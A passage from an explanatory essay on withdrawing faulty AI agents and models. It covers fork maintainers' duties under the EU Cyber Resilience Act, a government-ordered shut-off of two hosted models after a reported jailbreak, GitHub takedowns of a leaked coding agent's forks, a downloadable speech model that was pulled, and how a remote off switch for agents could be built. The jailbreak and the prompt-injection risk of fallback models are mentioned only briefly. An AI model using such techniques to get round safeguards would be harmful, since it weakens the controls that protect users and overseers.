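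The seller is better placed to reach people because the company in Porto has invoices, contact details and revenue. It also chose to add the invoice reader and keep the old email reader, and it can decide not to sell a fork it can't maintain. A duty on sellers gives them a reason to check their upstream before an incident, which a duty on Marlpit would not. I think these reasons outweigh the volunteers' knowledge of the code, because the CRA can make the seller share its findings with the volunteers, but no rule can give them a list of Dunnock's customers.

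The law will still affect the volunteers, because from December 2027 every company that sells a product containing Marlpit must tell them about the flaws it finds. A small team could struggle with even a fraction of the advisories that OpenClaw's maintainers handle. The duty to share a fix will help if the fix works on the original code. Many maintainers may also be unsure which rules apply to them. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the law's deadlines and unready for them.

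Placing the duty on sellers leaves out everyone who uses a free agent directly, which may be most of OpenClaw's users. It also fails when a seller closes. A manufacturer that shuts down must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it has no duty to find the makers of forks, so anyone still maintaining a fork of an abandoned agent such as Roo Code would have to learn of the closure some other way.

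A modest extra duty would help with the forks that companies do sell. The Commission can already specify the contents of an SBOM, and it could require sellers to list the upstream project and the commit at which the fork began. The seller knows both on the day it makes the copy, so recording them would take almost no work, and Marlpit's volunteers would not have to do anything.

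## Three attempts to withdraw AI software and models

A legal duty to withdraw a product is of little use if nobody can carry it out. Three attempts to withdraw AI software and models in 2025 and 2026 had very different results, mainly because different people held the copies.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude Code's source code | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it was | Two hosted models | Leaked code of a coding agent | A downloadable speech model |
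| Who withdrew it | Anthropic, after a US government order | Anthropic, through GitHub | Microsoft |
| How they located copies | No search needed | GitHub's record of forks | No announced search |
| What they disabled | All customers' access | About 8,100 repositories, later cut to 97 | Microsoft's code and its larger model |
| What remained | Anthropic's own copy | Other uploads and rewritten versions | Copies on other accounts and private computers |
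| How outsiders could check | Send the model a request | Read GitHub's public notices | Search for copies, without a complete list |

### Switching off two hosted models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, shared the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved customers. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees too. The department didn't explain its security concern in the letter, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5 (get around its safeguards).

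The order did not bar US citizens from using the models, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The company could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises a Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein. GM similarly recalled 824,000 extra cars because it couldn't trace about 5,000 switches.

The shut-off was simple because an agent that uses a hosted model sends each request to the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse to answer. Customers never had the model's weights, so there were no copies to find. Stopping supply also stopped all existing use, which makes this the one case where a withdrawal and a recall are the same act. The software's name didn't matter either, since Marlpit, Dunnock and any unknown fork would all have lost the model at once.

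An agent set to use only Fable 5 would have stopped working. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but Anthropic did not announce an automatic switch to them in its statement. Some agent frameworks switch models automatically. OpenClaw, for example, lets users list fallback models to try when the first choice fails. An agent with a fallback would have kept running under the same name with a different model, perhaps without its operator noticing.

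Withdrawing a model can create a new danger if an agent falls back to a less safe one. If Larch 4's provider withdraws it and the agent in Leeds falls back to Larch 4 Mini, which is more likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email, the tenants' bank details become less safe. Operators should test a fallback as carefully as their first choice, and an agent that handles sensitive data may do better to stop and wait.

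The withdrawal also provides a check on old records. An agent's log that shows replies from Fable 5 on 20 June probably recorded the model the agent requested, not the one that answered. A reseller still advertising Fable 5 that week was probably supplying a different model, which a test of the model's identity might have confirmed.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. Customers could not tell from the models' names whether Anthropic had changed the safeguards before restoring access. An operator investigating an incident with Fable 5 therefore needs to know whether it happened before 12 June or after 1 July.

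### Claude Code and 8,100 repositories

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was secret until the end of March 2026, when Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm with a *source map*, a file that lets people turn compressed code back into readable source files. The map exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic blamed human error in packaging.

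Anthropic removed the npm version, but people had posted the code on GitHub within hours. Anthropic then filed a complaint with GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a website from liability for hosting material if it promptly removes the material after a copyright complaint. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. They included the repository named in the complaint, nirholas/claude-code, and everything in its *fork network*, GitHub's record of which repositories users forked from one another. The account name nirholas also appears on one of the near-copies of clawdbot on npm.

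GitHub disabled so many because of an exception in its rules. It used to disable all forks automatically along with the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) ended that practice because forks can differ significantly from their parent, and it required copyright owners to examine and list each one. But under the current rules, GitHub may disable an entire network of more than 100 repositories if the owner swears that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent. The owner need only have reviewed a "representative number" of them, and GitHub doesn't investigate the forks itself. Anthropic had used this exception before, when GitHub applied one of Anthropic's notices to a network of 438 repositories in March 2025 (GitHub, 2025).

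This time the network included many forks of a different repository, which Anthropic had made public for examples, documentation and *skills* (instructions that teach the agent a task). One developer, Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Another received a notice about a fork that contained only skills, examples and documentation. The leaked copy was probably in the same network as Anthropic's public repository, perhaps because somebody had forked that repository and added the leaked files.

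Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the law blog IPKat, explains that GitHub could then reinstate the repositories that weren't direct copies. That left about 8,000 of the 8,100 disabled repositories to restore. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer in charge of Claude Code, said the notices to legitimate forks were unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix the problem.

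GitHub's figure of about 8,100 refers to repositories, but it is often wrongly described as a number of takedown requests or notices, including in IPKat's title and heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. GitHub's wording, which APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reproduces from PCMag, was an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". One complaint can disable thousands of projects, so the distinction shows how little each project was checked.

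### What a fork network gets wrong

A fork network records how people copied repositories on GitHub, but not what those repositories contain now. A search through the network therefore includes forks that never had the problem or no longer have it, and misses copies that people uploaded separately to GitHub or another website. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks of the leaked code before Anthropic removed the package, far more than the 97 repositories on its final list. The two counts may not cover the same things, but the list clearly didn't include every copy.

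A case from November 2026 shows the same problem on a larger scale. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a complaint about a program that unlocks paid features in a tool for modifying games. The complaint listed four files, but GitHub applied it to a network of 102,000 repositories. That is more than double the 47,228 repositories that TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports for all takedown notices in 2025. The network was large partly because the project told users to fork it to build the program.

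The developer of Wand-Enhancer deleted the four files, and the main repository is still online without them. At least some of the older forks stayed disabled. Fixing the original did not fix the forks or restore access to them, so each owner had to deal with the problem separately. GitHub lets an owner dispute the claim by sending a *counter notice*. It then restores the repository unless the complainant tells GitHub within 10 to 14 days that they have gone to court. That wait can be a problem for a business that depends on the fork.

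A safety recall that used fork networks would lead to the same mistakes. Lefeuvre and colleagues' search of commit histories is more precise, but about three in ten of the alarms they checked by hand were false. That error rate is tolerable for deciding whom to warn, but far too high for deciding which projects to delete.

A recall could copy GitHub's practice of publishing a redacted version of each notice and linking to it in place of the removed content. Someone who follows an old link to a disabled repository can then find out who asked for the removal and why. npm users could learn less from the gap between Claude Code 2.1.87 and 2.1.89, but Anthropic at least didn't reuse the number 2.1.88 for the corrected version.

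### The rewritten copies

Some developers rewrote the leaked TypeScript program instead of copying it. The best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, is in Python. PiunikaWeb calls Claw-Code "OpenCode", which is the name of an older coding agent, so a reader who searched for that name would find the wrong project.

Claw-Code stayed online while GitHub removed the direct copies. Its makers say independent audits found no Anthropic source code in it, but IPKat points out that this claim is legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code. A court could still decide that a close translation infringes copyright, even if no line is identical.

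Rewriting also defeats most methods for tracing a flaw. Claw-Code would share no file hashes or commits with Claude Code, and an SBOM tool would list them as unrelated packages. Yet if Claude Code approved a dangerous command by mistake, a faithful rewrite could have the same fault. Somebody would have to run the command in both programs to find out. A public test would help the makers of rewrites more than a list of affected versions.

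By 1 April, PiunikaWeb had reported suspicious npm packages aimed at developers trying to compile the leaked code. People who get software from an unofficial copy after a withdrawal may therefore be at greater risk than those who already had the original.

### VibeVoice after its removal

Microsoft released VibeVoice in August 2025. The model turns a written script into a spoken conversation and can imitate a voice from a short recording. Anyone could download the code and the model's two main sizes under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and redistribute software. In early September Microsoft disabled the code repository because people had used the model in ways the company hadn't intended. It also took down the larger model but left the smaller one on Hugging Face.

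Microsoft no longer supplied the larger model, but copies remained on other people's computers. A group using the name vibevoice-community put the code back on GitHub, and other accounts on Hugging Face offered the larger model's weights. Developers also made compressed versions that ran on cheaper hardware. Because the licence allowed all of this, Microsoft had little basis for a copyright complaint like Anthropic's.

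Hugging Face could find exact copies of a withdrawn model fairly easily, even renamed ones, by comparing the hashes of new uploads with those of the original. This would miss the compressed versions. Some uploaders declare which model theirs came from, but the original's page may no longer exist. Microsoft could have left the page up without the weights, and listed there the weights' hashes and the reason for the removal. Anyone who found one of these derivatives could then have followed its link to the warning.

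Microsoft also described two features for recognising VibeVoice's speech: an audible statement that AI had generated it and an inaudible watermark. The watermark could link a fraudulent phone call to the model but could not identify the computer that produced the call. Someone with the code may be able to remove both features.

The name also became less useful in December 2025, when Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. An inventory that lists only "VibeVoice" could now be referring to the withdrawn model, the one that remained available, or the new one.

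In an earlier withdrawal, in April 2024, Microsoft researchers took down a language model called WizardLM-2 soon after releasing it because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the model, and they uploaded it again. The missing test didn't show that the model was dangerous. Removing the official page didn't make the copies safer, and publishing the test results later would have been more useful to people who still ran the model.

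### What each measure reaches

A volunteer project or small company cannot do what Anthropic did with Fable 5 unless it also runs the model, but it still has several ways to reach people who use a faulty agent.

| Measure | Reaches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | People and scanners that search for a listed name | Unlisted forks and people who never check |
| Package deprecation | People who install the package later | Running copies and forks with their own package |
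| Removal of a package version | New installations from that registry | Running copies and stored downloads |
| Blocked version | Companies and services that enforce the block | Copies that report another version |
| Revoked key | Every agent that needs the key, under any name | Agents with another key or a local model |
| Update | Deployments that accept updates from the publisher | Most forks and copies with updates turned off |

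When someone installs a deprecated npm package, npm displays a warning but still installs it. This would suit a rename like OpenClaw's, because the warning on the clawdbot package could direct people to openclaw. The warning would not reach someone who installed clawdbot in January and left it running.

Blocking a version is stricter. Many companies install packages through their own internal registry, where the administrator can refuse marlpit 2.3.1. A model provider could also refuse requests from that version if the framework includes its version in each request. Dunnock might report "Dunnock 1.0.0", but if it still reports the version of Marlpit it came from, the provider would block it even after the consultant in Porto had fixed it.

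Revoking a key depends much less on names. An agent usually needs one secret key to use a hosted model and another to use the operator's mailbox. In Leeds, the agency can revoke the mailbox key within minutes, without knowing whether the fault is in Marlpit, Larch 4 or its own settings. The agent then can't read or send email, but its other tools keep working. This is the best first step for an operator who suspects a leak. But the agency has to know about the problem first, and Marlpit's maintainers can't revoke the agency's key.

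An update is the only measure in the table that repairs the agent, so the others are mostly stopgaps until one is ready. The measures work best together. Marlpit's maintainers could publish an advisory and an update on the same day, deprecate the old version, and ask the makers of known forks to do the same. The agency would keep the mailbox key revoked until it had installed the update and tested the agent with the malicious email.

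### Who controls the off switch

Marlpit's maintainers could go further and build in a remote off switch that would let them stop every copy with one message. This would protect even the many operators who ignore warnings, as many car owners do. It would also give somebody the power to stop other people's work, which is hard to justify without rules for using that power.

The order against Anthropic shows why the rules matter. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but because the government didn't set out its concerns in the letter, customers couldn't judge whether the shut-off was necessary.

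The lack of an explanation also encouraged suspicion about the motive. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and that some people linked the decision to the Pentagon's February designation of the company as a supply chain risk. R Street Institute explains that Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but it is difficult for a government to show that it wasn't when there is no published standard for using a shut-off power.

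Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model. R Street Institute argues that the order amounted to compulsory approval before release, which a recent executive order had expressly ruled out. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion about the government's wider approach. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

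Customers may respond by avoiding products that somebody else can switch off. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it. Some may instead choose downloadable models, which nobody can recall if a serious fault appears.

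Even a justified shut-off can interrupt essential work. In March 2016 a programmer removed a small package called left-pad from npm after a dispute over the name of another package. Thousands of projects depended on it, and developers could not build or install them until npm restored it about two hours later. Few of those developers had chosen left-pad themselves, and many had probably never heard of it. An agent can also be hidden inside other software. If the dental clinic in Ghent uses Dunnock to book emergency appointments, stopping the whole agent on a Saturday could leave patients without treatment.

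Attackers would also want control of the switch. Strangers took over some of OpenClaw's old account names within seconds. If Marlpit's copies accepted any stop message sent from a certain web address, whoever acquired that address could shut them all down or send them malware disguised as a repair. The agent should therefore accept only messages signed with the project's secret key, and the project should require two maintainers to approve each message.

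A narrower switch would avoid much of the harm. The message could list the affected commits and turn off only the dangerous function, such as sending files without a person's approval. It could expire after a week unless the maintainers renewed it, so a mistake would not last indefinitely. The agent would tell the operator what had changed and why, and the operator could turn the function back on after reading the warning. Operators who never read warnings would keep the safer setting, and the clinic could still book its patients.

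Operators of open-source software can delete even this switch. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator could remove it in a few minutes, and so could a company that doesn't trust the maintainers. The more work the switch can interrupt, the more people will remove it, and if it shares code with the update check, those people will also stop receiving warnings. The maintainers should keep the two separate so that an operator can refuse the switch and still be warned about the flaw.
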